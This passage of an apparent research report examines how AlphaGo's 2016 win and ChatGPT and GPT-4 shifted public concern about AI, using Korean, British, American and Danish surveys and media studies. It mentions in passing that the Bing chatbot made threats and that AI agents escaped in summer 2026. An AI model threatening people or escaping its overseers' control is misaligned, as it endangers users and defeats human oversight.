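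Another possible explanation is the contest itself. Most Koreans presumably wanted the human to win, so they probably thought of AlphaGo as an opponent. People who first encounter AI in a translation app have less reason to think of it that way. Kim Ji-yeon's *A Case Study of AlphaGo* (2017) compared the match to an extended Turing test (a test in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person) and argued that the social side of the judging mattered more than the machine's performance. If so, a contest that millions of people judge together could affect opinion differently from a product that each person tries alone, even if both show the same technical advance.

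### A British survey from the same week

Many accounts of AlphaGo mention a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 people for the British Science Association. Conn presented the survey and AlphaGo together as the week's important AI news, and reported that 60% of the public feared AI would take over jobs and 36% feared it would destroy humanity. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) gives the survey's milder wording, in which 60% thought that robots and AI programs would lead to fewer jobs within ten years, and 36% believed that the development of AI "poses a threat to the long term survival of humanity".

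The survey can't measure the effect of the match, because it came out too early. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) appeared on 11 March, when AlphaGo led 2–0 and Lee could still have won. The coverage does not give the dates of the interviews, and Robohub noted that the association had not linked to the full results. The reference list of *Us vs. Them* dates the survey to 2015. But the respondents all answered before Lee lost the match, and they had probably not seen any of the games, because pollsters need time to weight the answers and write up the results.

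If anything, the survey is a baseline showing that a substantial minority of the British public was already worried before AlphaGo beat Lee. People had other reasons to worry, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race. YouGov asked Americans about that warning the same month, in *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead*. It found that 27% thought AI probably would lead to the end of humanity and 50% thought it probably would not. The 27% and the 36% are not comparable because the countries and the questions differ.

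People also worried about automation before the match. Pew Research Center's *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (2016), published the day before the first game, found that two-thirds of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work done by humans within 50 years, although most workers expected their own jobs to survive. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which analysed decades of *New York Times* articles, found that the fear of losing control of AI had become more than three times as common in AI coverage as in the 1980s. An increase in this fear after AlphaGo could just be a continuation of that trend.

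Three days after the last game, YouGov (2016) told 5,018 British adults about AlphaGo's victory and asked whether AI's possibilities made them more excited or more afraid. No answer got more than 37%. The reminder of the match may have affected the answers, and no earlier poll had asked the same question. Longer-term evidence suggests that the effect on Britain was small. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), the share who named robots or AI among the most likely causes of human extinction was 5% in 2016 and 7% in early 2022.

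### South Korea's money

The South Korean government responded on 14 March, with one game of the match still to play. The trade ministry met experts from industry, universities and research institutes, and promised to raise annual research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion to 20 billion won (about $16.8 million), according to ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*. On 17 March the science ministry presented a larger plan. The state would spend 1 trillion won ($840 million) on AI research over five years and support a research centre that several private companies were setting up near Seoul, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. President Park Geun-hye also announced a new council to reform the country's research and development.

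The South Korean government took further steps that year. In May it added "intelligence information" to the strategic industries in its national technology plan, according to ETNews. In August it announced nine national research projects, including one on AI, worth a total of 1.6 trillion won, according to Netmanias' *South Korea to invest $1.46 billion (KRW 1.6 trillion)* (2016). Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at the state institute that plans and evaluates science spending, put the AI project alone at 768 billion won. These announcements probably overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

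The timing and contemporary accounts both suggest that the match mattered. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* described the science ministry's strategy as a response to soaring public attention. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post in 2017 (*Now it's personal*) that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase since the match, and that the government had paid little attention to it before.

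Much of the five-year AI research plan that South Korea announced two days after the match was older than the match, and two days was probably too soon to have designed it from scratch. The government had launched Exobrain, a ten-year AI software project, in 2013. *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (Kim Byung-woon, 2016), submitted on 15 February, more than three weeks before the first game, proposed long-term basic research, training and legal changes. ETNews wrote that the science ministry had decided to "speed up" its work on an intelligent information society. This fits Kingdon's account, in which an event helps existing proposals. The match probably brought the plan forward and made it bigger.

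The effect on Korean research is less clear. Lee Dong-wook described fierce competition for the new grants, with some applicants presenting existing projects as AI, so part of the announced money presumably paid for work that would have happened anyway. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a KAIST computing professor, told the *South China Morning Post* that there had been "little change" in practice, although the government, businesses and the media now saw that AI was important. The policy did outlast the excitement. After President Park lost office in 2017, the next administration took up the drive to lead the Fourth Industrial Revolution, as Korea Exposé noted.

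### Did anyone become more cautious?

AlphaGo may have started a race to invest while doing little to make governments careful. The Korean record mostly supports this reading, since the fear of falling behind became an argument for building AI sooner. At the meeting of 14 March, the trade ministry also promised to "drastically ease regulations". *JoongAng Ilbo* wanted the government to revise the law to speed up investment.

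The Korean response also included some caution. The trade ministry planned a consultative committee on ethical problems and job insecurity. The World Bank called the Korean approach "twofold" because the science ministry also promised a second strategy on AI's wider effects on society. The government produced a long-term plan for an intelligent information society that December (Sung and Hwang, *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, 2017). In June 2017, the Korea Institute of Public Administration's *Survey of Experts' Perceptions of Risk from the Spread of AI* (2017) asked specialists about the dangers of AI to propose ways of governing them. Jang later questioned about 150 people in universities, research institutes and the law for *Survey of Expert Opinion on the Legal Issues of AI*, and described the survey as the first of its kind in the country.

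These efforts produced committees, plans and questionnaires, while the money went to research and industry. None of them limited what an AI developer could do. It's also hard to attribute the caution in particular to the match, since any government that spends heavily on a new technology is likely to commission a few studies of its side effects.

The government documents with the most emphasis on safety came from the United States, even though Americans had shown far less distress about the match than Koreans had. In October 2016 the White House published a report on preparing for AI and a national research plan, according to a list of government AI plans by SPRi, a Korean software policy institute. The report covered fairness, safety and regulation. The research plan had seven strategies, including one on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI and another on keeping AI systems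 safe and secure.

### Was it China's "Sputnik moment"?

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many writers trace the plan to AlphaGo's victory, which they call China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into a space race. Kim Dong-cheol, a professor at Hansung University, takes the phrase from *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, so he had an inside view of the program but also a reason to think that it changed history.

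Some more direct evidence comes from a 2017 *New York Times* report that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI thought Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. The match's enormous Chinese audience also makes it plausible that senior officials noticed. In May 2017, less than two months before the plan came out, AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world.

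That last coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, since a plan covering so much of the Chinese state must have taken longer than two months to write. If AlphaGo prompted it, the match in Seoul is the more likely cause. But Chinese AI policy was already under way by then. The official guidelines for a programme called "Internet Plus" had made AI a priority in July 2015, and SPRi's list includes a three-year Chinese AI action plan from May 2016 that was part of the same programme. Chinese officials could also read the American plans of October 2016, and a rival government's strategy seems at least as likely as a Go match to have prompted the Chinese plan.

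*The Asia Business Daily* claimed more broadly that the match was a catalyst for countries around the world to rush for AI technology. The dates in SPRi's list are consistent with that claim. Japan's new AI strategy council dates from April 2016, the Chinese action plan from May, and the American and Korean plans from later that year. But the dates are also consistent with every government responding to the same rapid progress in machine learning and the same corporate investment, with AlphaGo as the most famous example. The match probably made it easier to win support for AI from Chinese leaders who were already interested in it. Historians would need drafts or minutes from before March 2016 to show that it did more than that.

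### Why South Korea?

The usual explanation for the strong Korean reaction is that Go, or *baduk*, is a source of cultural pride in South Korea, that people could watch every move live, and that Lee was a national hero who lost in his own capital. Korea Exposé wrote that AI became "personal" once it had beaten one of the country's brightest minds. In Birkland's terms, the loss fell on a definable community, because it affected South Koreans more than people elsewhere.

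But South Korea had all three features, so the Korean case can't show which mattered. China would be a useful comparison because it shared the game and the broadcast, but the champion who lost in 2016 was Korean. If matching polls existed for the two countries, a larger rise in concern in South Korea would suggest that the champion's nationality mattered. The Korean editorials also suggest a fourth explanation, that South Koreans saw their country as a technology leader and learned in public that it was behind. This would explain the investment better than love of Go does, although it has less to do with fear of AI.

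Later surveys do not establish how much worry remained. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) asked people in eight countries what feelings AI brought to mind. Only 6% of South Koreans expressed excitement, compared with 10–37% in the other countries, but South Korea also had the largest shares who found AI useful (19%) and futuristic (38%). The paper links these responses to the country's long exposure to technology and its unusually high number of robots. South Koreans' low excitement may reflect worry about AI or just familiarity with it.

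Go players got used to AI. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026) studied ten years of Korean Go broadcasts, in which commentators now routinely pass on a program's evaluation of each position. One commentator told viewers that a line of play would raise the chance of winning to 55%, but that a human could not really play that way. The wider public has been less comfortable with AI. *2025 Survey of Perceptions of AI* (Lee So-yeon, 2025), a report for the polling company Hankook Research, found both hope and worry about AI among Koreans, who did not think the country had prepared enough for the risks. By then they had also had ChatGPT for almost three years, so their worry may not be due to AlphaGo.

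## Did ChatGPT and GPT-4 raise public concern, and did the rise last?

Americans became much more concerned about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, as ChatGPT spread and OpenAI released GPT-4. They were just as concerned in June 2026. The two systems probably caused much of this rise, directly or through the warnings that followed them, but no poll can separate their effects. Worry about human extinction was less steady. Far more people in Britain named AI as a likely cause of extinction in 2023 than in 2022. In the United States, concern that AI would end the human race fell between 2023 and 2024 but had recovered by 2026.

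### The Pew series

Pew Research Center began asking Americans how they felt about AI before ChatGPT appeared. Nobody seems to have done this in South Korea before AlphaGo's match. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The results and interview dates below come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

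| Interview dates | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 interviews began 12 days after the launch of ChatGPT, so they give nearly, but not quite, a "before" reading. Concern was only one point higher than it had been 13 months earlier. Few respondents can have had much experience of ChatGPT by then. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in 2023 only 18% of adults had ever used it. If the launch had already worried some people by mid-December, the full rise was slightly larger than the 14 points between that survey and the next.

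The rise is too large to be due to chance. Pew's 2026 survey of 3,488 people had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, and the difference between two surveys of that precision would have a margin of about 2.5 points. The change of wording after 2021 doesn't explain the rise either, because Pew asked the same question in December 2022 and August 2023.

Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone can join the "more concerned" group by becoming less excited, without becoming more worried. Between the two surveys, the share who felt both equally fell by 10 points and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. Some of the 14-point rise in the "more concerned" group may therefore come from people who were already worried about AI and lost their excitement about it.

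In the three years since August 2023, the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, well above its earlier level. Downs's cycle implies that concern should decline after it peaks. Pew's surveys are too far apart to rule out a higher peak in the spring of 2023 that had passed by August, but concern has not declined further since then.

### Which event caused the rise?

We can't tell from Pew's surveys which events worried people, because more than seven months passed between the December 2022 and August 2023 surveys. ChatGPT gained users throughout those months, the Bing chatbot made threats in February, and GPT-4 was released in March. Later in March, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI systems. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by prominent AI researchers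 and executives, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

A smaller series of surveys helps a little in dating the rise in concern. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, asked Americans in December 2022 and again in April 2023 to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without suggesting any answers. The share who mentioned AI rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. (The Observatory called this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.) The open letter, GPT-4 and the Bing chatbot could all have contributed to this increase, but the extinction statement could not, because it came out a month after the second survey.

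The increase is also rather uncertain. The April figure comes from 350 people, about 43 of whom mentioned AI. If the American sample in December was about the same size, the rise was 5.4 ± 4.3 points. The Observatory suggested that media coverage of ChatGPT might explain the rise. This is plausible, because at least 80% of the respondents in each of its April surveys had heard of the chatbot, but most of them had presumably heard other AI news too.

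Comparing results from different pollsters does not help to date the rise in concern. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. In April, after GPT-4 and the open letter had appeared, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans and found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Differences between the polls are a likelier explanation for this gap than a large increase in optimism. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities offered more answers between the extremes.

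The warnings may also not have been entirely separate from the demonstrations. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, the proposed pause applied to training models more capable than GPT-4, so the letter was at least partly a response to that model. If GPT-4 led to the letter and the letter worried people, their worry was an indirect effect of GPT-4. But that effect would have depended on people who were ready to interpret the event, as Birkland's work on advocates suggests. If AI researchers had said nothing about GPT-4, it might have worried far fewer people.

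The case that the events together raised concern is much stronger. Concern barely changed for more than a year, rose by 14 points in less than eight months, and then barely changed for three years. A gradual shift in public opinion would not produce that pattern. Something in those eight months changed how Americans felt about AI, and the launch of ChatGPT set off most of the known relevant events in that period.

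### Extinction: the British tracker

YouGov's British tracker asks people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, and then to 17% over the next 15 months (YouGov, 2023). No other cause on the list rose during those 15 months. A general increase in pessimism is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it should have led people to choose several of the other causes more often too.

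The 2023 poll of 2,076 people took place on 31 May and 1 June, immediately after the extinction statement came out (Field, 2023, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). Newspapers had just covered the statement heavily, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to it within days. The 17% may therefore include a brief reaction to the headlines on top of any effect of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

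Respondents also seem to have changed their minds about what might cause extinction, but not about how soon it might happen. Around one in ten expected an extinction event in their lifetime, roughly the same share as the year before. In a separate question, only 17% of Britons said that when they thought about AI, they first thought of its potential to bring about an apocalypse, while 52% first thought of everyday effects such as jobs.

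Support for precautions rose more. In 2023, 64% of British adults wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from about 44% in 2022 and 27% in 2016. Even before ChatGPT, YouGov had described the rise in support as the biggest change in its list of threats since 2016. By the middle of 2023, support had risen another 20 points or so, whereas the earlier pace of about three points a year would have added roughly four.

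The same tracker also covered Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with polls taken much closer together. In January 2022, the month before the invasion, 43% of British adults chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction. Soon after the invasion, YouGov found that the share had risen to 61%, while every other cause stayed about the same. The invasion almost certainly caused the increase, because the polls were only weeks apart and concern rose only about the threat that the invasion made more vivid. Fifteen months later the share was 55%, so about two-thirds of the rise had lasted, but the war was still going on.

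The Ukraine result shows that a single event can substantially change answers to the tracker. The AI evidence lacks polls from November 2022, January 2023 and April 2023, which could have shown whether the share choosing AI rose after ChatGPT, after GPT-4 and the letter, or only after the extinction statement.

YouGov asked British adults the question again on 20–21 January 2025 (Field, 2025, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). Shawcroft, writing for a British disarmament campaign in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, reported that two-thirds chose nuclear war. That report does not give the share who chose AI, so it does not show whether the British rise lasted.

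### Extinction: the American question

In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November and 36% in late 2024. The ten-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the margin of error for the difference is about four points, even with a generous allowance for weighting.

YouGov found that the share of Americans who were very concerned barely fell at first, from 19% in April 2023 to 18% in November. But the share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%, and fewer people were unsure. By November, many people had presumably heard the warnings about extinction and decided that they did not believe them.

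The series can show that concern declined after the spring of 2023, but it started three weeks after GPT-4's release and has no reading from before ChatGPT, so it cannot show an earlier rise. The British tracker makes such a rise in the United States likely.

Differences between the polls also make the decline less certain. Besides the changes in who was surveyed, the first poll had only three questions, while by 2026 YouGov was asking about extinction at the end of a long list of questions about AI, including deepfakes, machine consciousness and the use of deadly force. Thinking about more immediate dangers first might make extinction seem less worrying, or it might put people in a worse mood and make them more worried. If the question's position lowered the later figures, part of the measured decline does not reflect a real drop in concern.

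Concern did decline, but it was back at 45% by April 2026. The answers were almost the same as three years earlier, with 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The decline now looks more like a temporary dip than the textbook case of Downs's cycle it resembled at the end of 2024.

### How strong was the worry?

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities questioned whether that month's 46% figure meant that nearly half of Americans were living in fear of AI. It pointed out that people might call themselves "very concerned" without feeling anxious, so it asked how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot.

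Rethink Priorities also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. About 9% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. When asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

The extinction statement had more public support than these numbers might suggest. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) describes a poll that Rethink Priorities ran on 2–3 June, within days of the statement's publication. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) reports that 59% of Americans in that poll agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Respondents can agree that something should be a global priority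 without giving anything up, so the 59% is weak evidence about salience. It also doesn't show that the statement raised concern, because nobody had asked the question before.

### A rise that lasted and a rise that did not

From 2023 to late 2024, Pew's measure of general concern stayed level while YouGov's measure of extinction concern fell by ten points. One explanation is that the two questions measure different worries, and the results by age support this. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The order was reversed in Pew's survey that August, when 61% of the oldest group were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 42% of those under 30.

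If the worries differ, they could also have different sources. Most people know about the risk of extinction only from what others say about it. In the spring of 2023, famous researchers and company heads were warning about it in the news, and many people may have stopped thinking about it when those warnings became less prominent. People who use AI in daily life don't need warnings to keep it in mind. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT by 2026, though part of the increase since 2023 may come from a change in the survey question. About half used some chatbot, and 60% read AI summaries at the top of their search results.

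Rethink Priorities found some support for this explanation in the correlations between people's answers. Worrying about AI in daily life was more strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting it to cause extinction. The organisation thought that harms such as job losses might be easier to imagine. But "more harm than good" is such a broad judgement that it would probably correlate with almost any kind of worry.

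*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses similar reasoning to argue that campaigners should stop trying to mobilise people directly around extinction. It calls the Center for AI Safety's statement apparently the most successful attempt so far to win public attention for extinction risk, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. The rise in British support for contingency plans counts somewhat against this argument, since it came just when the warnings were loudest. However, wanting the government to have a plan takes much less commitment than writing to a member of parliament about it.

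The explanation also fits poorly with what happened after 2024. In both March 2025 and April 2026, 54% of Americans told YouGov they felt cautious about advances in AI and 47% said they felt concerned. Over the same 13 months, the share concerned about extinction rose from 37% to 45%. Concern about extinction seems to change more than general feelings about AI, both upward and downward.

Some of the contrast may also come from differences between the surveys. Pew asked a probability sample the same question roughly once a year, while YouGov used an opt-in panel and varied the format. Pew's question also measures concern relative to excitement, so its result can stay high if people worry less but remain disappointed with AI. The contrast is probably too large for method to explain all of it, but nobody has settled the matter by asking both questions in the same survey every year.

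### People who think of extinction by AI unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory's open question gives a third picture, in which there was no decline at all. After 12% in April 2023, the share of Americans who mentioned AI was 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025, as Otto reported. It had reached 34% by the time of Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which followed the escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026. ("Xrisk" is short for existential risk.)

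The change from 12% to 15% could easily be chance in samples of about 300, so there may have been no change in the year after GPT-4. The later increases are too large to be chance alone. They suggest that the idea of extinction by AI kept spreading while YouGov found less concern about it. These findings are compatible because people can learn that some experts fear extinction from AI, and recall it when asked for possible causes, without being worried themselves. The open-ended question is closer to a measure of attention than of concern.

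The samples are a weakness. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants (Otto, 2023, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*). In the discussion of that article, Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Such people might hear about AI sooner than others. The Observatory itself calls its method rough, says some respondents do not take the questions seriously, and attaches little meaning to the 34% level on its own.

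A larger British survey used almost the same open question. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 people and weighted their answers to match the adult population. It estimated that 9% would name AI unprompted, while 58% would name climate change and 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. A year earlier, nearly twice as many people (17%) had picked AI from YouGov's list. Climate change, however, scored higher on the open question than on the list, partly because most people given the open question filled in all three blanks, while those given the list picked only about two items. Rethink Priorities suggested that fewer people may name AI than pick it from a list because they find extinction by AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or because they think of it but fear looking silly if they write it down.

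### Young adults kept moving

Pew's steady total since 2023 conceals large changes in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
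| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, roughly as one would expect if the cause was a set of events that everyone heard about at the same time. After 2023, concern rose another 13 points among adults under 30 and 3 points among those aged 30 to 49. It changed little among the oldest adults and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, reversing three-quarters of their earlier rise.

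Estimates for one age group are less precise than the total, but changes of 12 or 13 points are too large to dismiss. Younger people aging into the 50-to-64 group explain little of its fall in concern. About a fifth of the group had been under 50 in 2023, and if concern had stayed at that year's levels, their joining would have lowered the group's figure by only about two points.

This pattern is easier to explain by something that affects young adults more in their daily lives, most obviously work, than by another AI event in 2024 or 2025. Older people would have heard about such an event too, and it would have had to worry the young while reassuring people in their fifties. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share of all adults rose from 64%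 to 71%. Many people under 30 are looking for their first proper job, so a shrinking job market would hurt them early.

Expectations about jobs cannot fully explain the changes in concern. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while general concern fell by 9 points. Perhaps people close to retirement expect other workers to bear the losses, or perhaps they have found AI useful and less strange than they feared. Pew's figures do not show which. Young people might also have become more concerned because of what they read and what their friends say, in which case news would still matter even if no single day's news caused the rise.

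### Does using AI make people worry less?

If daily experience shapes concern, people who use AI should come to see it differently from people who don't. The simplest comparisons are hard to interpret. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, and that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Both results could just reflect age, because young people use AI more and were also the most worried about extinction in general.

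*Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it analysed a Danish panel survey that the same 5,899 people answered in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, and again in 2024. Participants said whether they thought the benefits of AI in health care were greater than, equal to or smaller than the risks, or that they did not know. By 2024, 20% had used ChatGPT.

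The difference between ChatGPT users and non-users was clearest among people who had been unsure in 2022. Of those who went on to use ChatGPT, 29% had come to see mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of those who did not. After adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighting to resemble the local population, the odds of moving from "don't know" to "benefits" rather than staying unsure were an estimated 3.2 times as high for users (95% interval 2.3 to 4.4). Among people who had seen mainly benefits in 2022, 71% of users kept that view, compared with 52% of non-users.

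The sample as a whole became more negative. The share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw mainly risks doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. Isaksen and colleagues described these trends as less pronounced among people who had used ChatGPT. In the unweighted percentages, though, the share seeing mainly benefits fell by 5.8 points in both groups, from 61.5% to 55.7% among users and from 35.1% to 29.3% among non-users. The share seeing mainly risks rose slightly more among users. Users started out much more favourable and few of them were unsure, so the unsure users who came to see mainly benefits added little to the group's total.

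These results are compatible with ChatGPT making people more definite in their views without making them much more positive overall. Users who already had an opinion were considerably less likely than non-users to switch to "don't know". In the unweighted analysis, unsure people who used ChatGPT were more likely to move towards "risks" as well as "benefits".

Even the link between using ChatGPT and certainty may not be causal. Participants chose whether to use it, and those who did were younger, better educated and more often men. Some unsure people may have tried ChatGPT because they were already becoming curious about AI. The preceding questions also differed between the two surveys, which could have shifted everyone's answers. The sample was unusual too, with an average age of 65 and about half the participants living with diabetes. Of the 90,854 people invited to the original survey,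 only 12,755 had agreed to further contact.

The growth in scepticism can't have come mainly from people trying ChatGPT and disliking it, because four-fifths of the participants had never tried it. A quarter of those non-users had not heard of it. Isaksen and colleagues mention media coverage as one possible influence. They note that a British government tracker also found growing pessimism about AI between 2021 and 2023, partly because of worries about data and privacy.

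Young Americans' own use of AI may not be what worries them either. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Someone can find a chatbot useful for an essay or a job application and still worry more about AI because their classmates, competitors and future employers use it too.

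## Do news stories and arguments about AI risk change what people think?

News coverage probably helped people learn that ChatGPT existed, but researchers have not been able to show that it changed what readers thought of the chatbot. Direct warnings have a clearer effect. In experiments, people who read that AI could destroy humanity rated the danger somewhat higher afterwards. Nobody knows how long these changes last, because the researchers measured them only straight after the reading.

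News coverage of an AI event may not make the public more worried, although many people assume it does. Journalists may treat the event as good news, or write about different dangers from the ones that frightened the experts. Readers may learn that a new system exists without adopting the reporter's view of it.

### More stories, and more of them about danger

Coverage of AI grew after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 English-language articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 of the most visited free news sites in the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842 articles, which is more than sixfold, not tenfold as stated in the paper's abstract.

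Ryazanov and colleagues also found that the share of articles with danger-related language rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. They identified this language with a program that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or someone being at risk. The number of such articles works out to about 50 a month before the launch and about 377 after. Roughly four-fifths of the increase came from growth in AI coverage overall, and the rest from the higher share.

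A closer reading showed a bigger change in tone. Two annotators each read 400 sentences with danger-related language, half from each period. They judged that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the rest, AI played a neutral role or protected people from harm. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but vague references to AI's dangers also roughly doubled.

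The growth in coverage may be exaggerated, because the articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles were published before the launch. The study also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of other events in those months. Language about warnings became three times as common, and the later articles referred more often to executives and political leaders. Some of the alarm in the coverage may therefore have come from people such as those who signed the March 2023 open letter, rather than from journalists' reactions to the chatbot.

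*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of Swedish newspaper opinion pieces about short-term AI risks rose sharply from January 2023, while the number about long-term risks rose more modestly. The researchers read 74 opinion pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023. They classified 31 as mainly about short-term risks, such as police use of unreliable facial recognition, and 11 as mainly about long-term or hypothetical risks, including extinction. The other 32 made no central argument about risk.

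Very few people wrote the 11 Swedish pieces about long-term risk. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of them, and one mathematician was responsible for four. No politician, non-governmental organisation or academic computer scientist wrote any. With such small numbers, one professor can noticeably change how much a country's newspapers discuss extinction. Three coders divided the texts among themselves, so the classification also depended on personal judgement. Opinion pieces may differ from ordinary news reports, because they reflect what outside writers submit as well as what editors want.

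### The social amplification of risk

In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to hazards that experts consider minor and ignores hazards that experts consider serious. In their account, people learn about a hazard from signals that pass through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, campaign groups and friends. A station can amplify a signal by repeating it, dramatising it or linking it to a familiar fear, or weaken it by playing it down or not passing it on. People's reactions then have effects such as lost sales, protests or new laws, which can reach far beyond the people the hazard harmed.

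The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody directly but did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths every year but gets little attention. Similarly, two AI events that reveal the same danger could cause very different amounts of worry, depending on who passes on the news and how.

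Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, applied the framework to 56,468 South Korean news articles and 68,393 public comments from early 2023 to mid-2024. They found that the media amplified the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text or images), but that this influence stayed largely confined to particular stations. News coverage and public comments differed clearly in how they treated the risks. They expected public discussion to move from ethics and regulation towards the wider consequences of industrial change.

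If newspapers and their readers saw AI differently in 2023, they may have done so in 2016 too, which is a reason for caution about the Korean headlines that described an AI "phobia" after AlphaGo's victory. However, people who comment on the news are not a random sample of the public, so Kim and Jung's comparison is between journalists and an unusually vocal part of their audience. Their data also begin after ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show how much the launch changed either group's views.

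### Who talked about ChatGPT?

On social media, people can react to an event without waiting for a journalist to describe it. Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between its launch and 1 February 2023. Using an AI model, they classified 51% of the tweets as neutral, 31% as positive and about 18% as negative. Most of these users were therefore not alarmed, at least in public.

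Rauchfleisch and colleagues also inferred the occupations of about 494,000 users from their profiles. People in jobs that need programming skills tended to join the discussion early, and people in jobs that need mathematics were more positive. People whose jobs depend on writing tended to join later and were less positive. For each extra point on the measure of writing skill, the odds that a tweet was positive rather than neutral were about 10% lower.

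Economic interest is a plausible explanation, since a chatbot that writes could help a programmer but replace a copywriter. This fits well with one episode in the data, a tweet from 10 December 2022 in which a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. The tweet spread widely and angered many writers, editors and artists, who raised concerns about ethics and the value of creative work. The book seems to have alarmed them more than ChatGPT's launch ten days earlier. This is consistent with Birkland's view that an event has more power when it harms a definable community.

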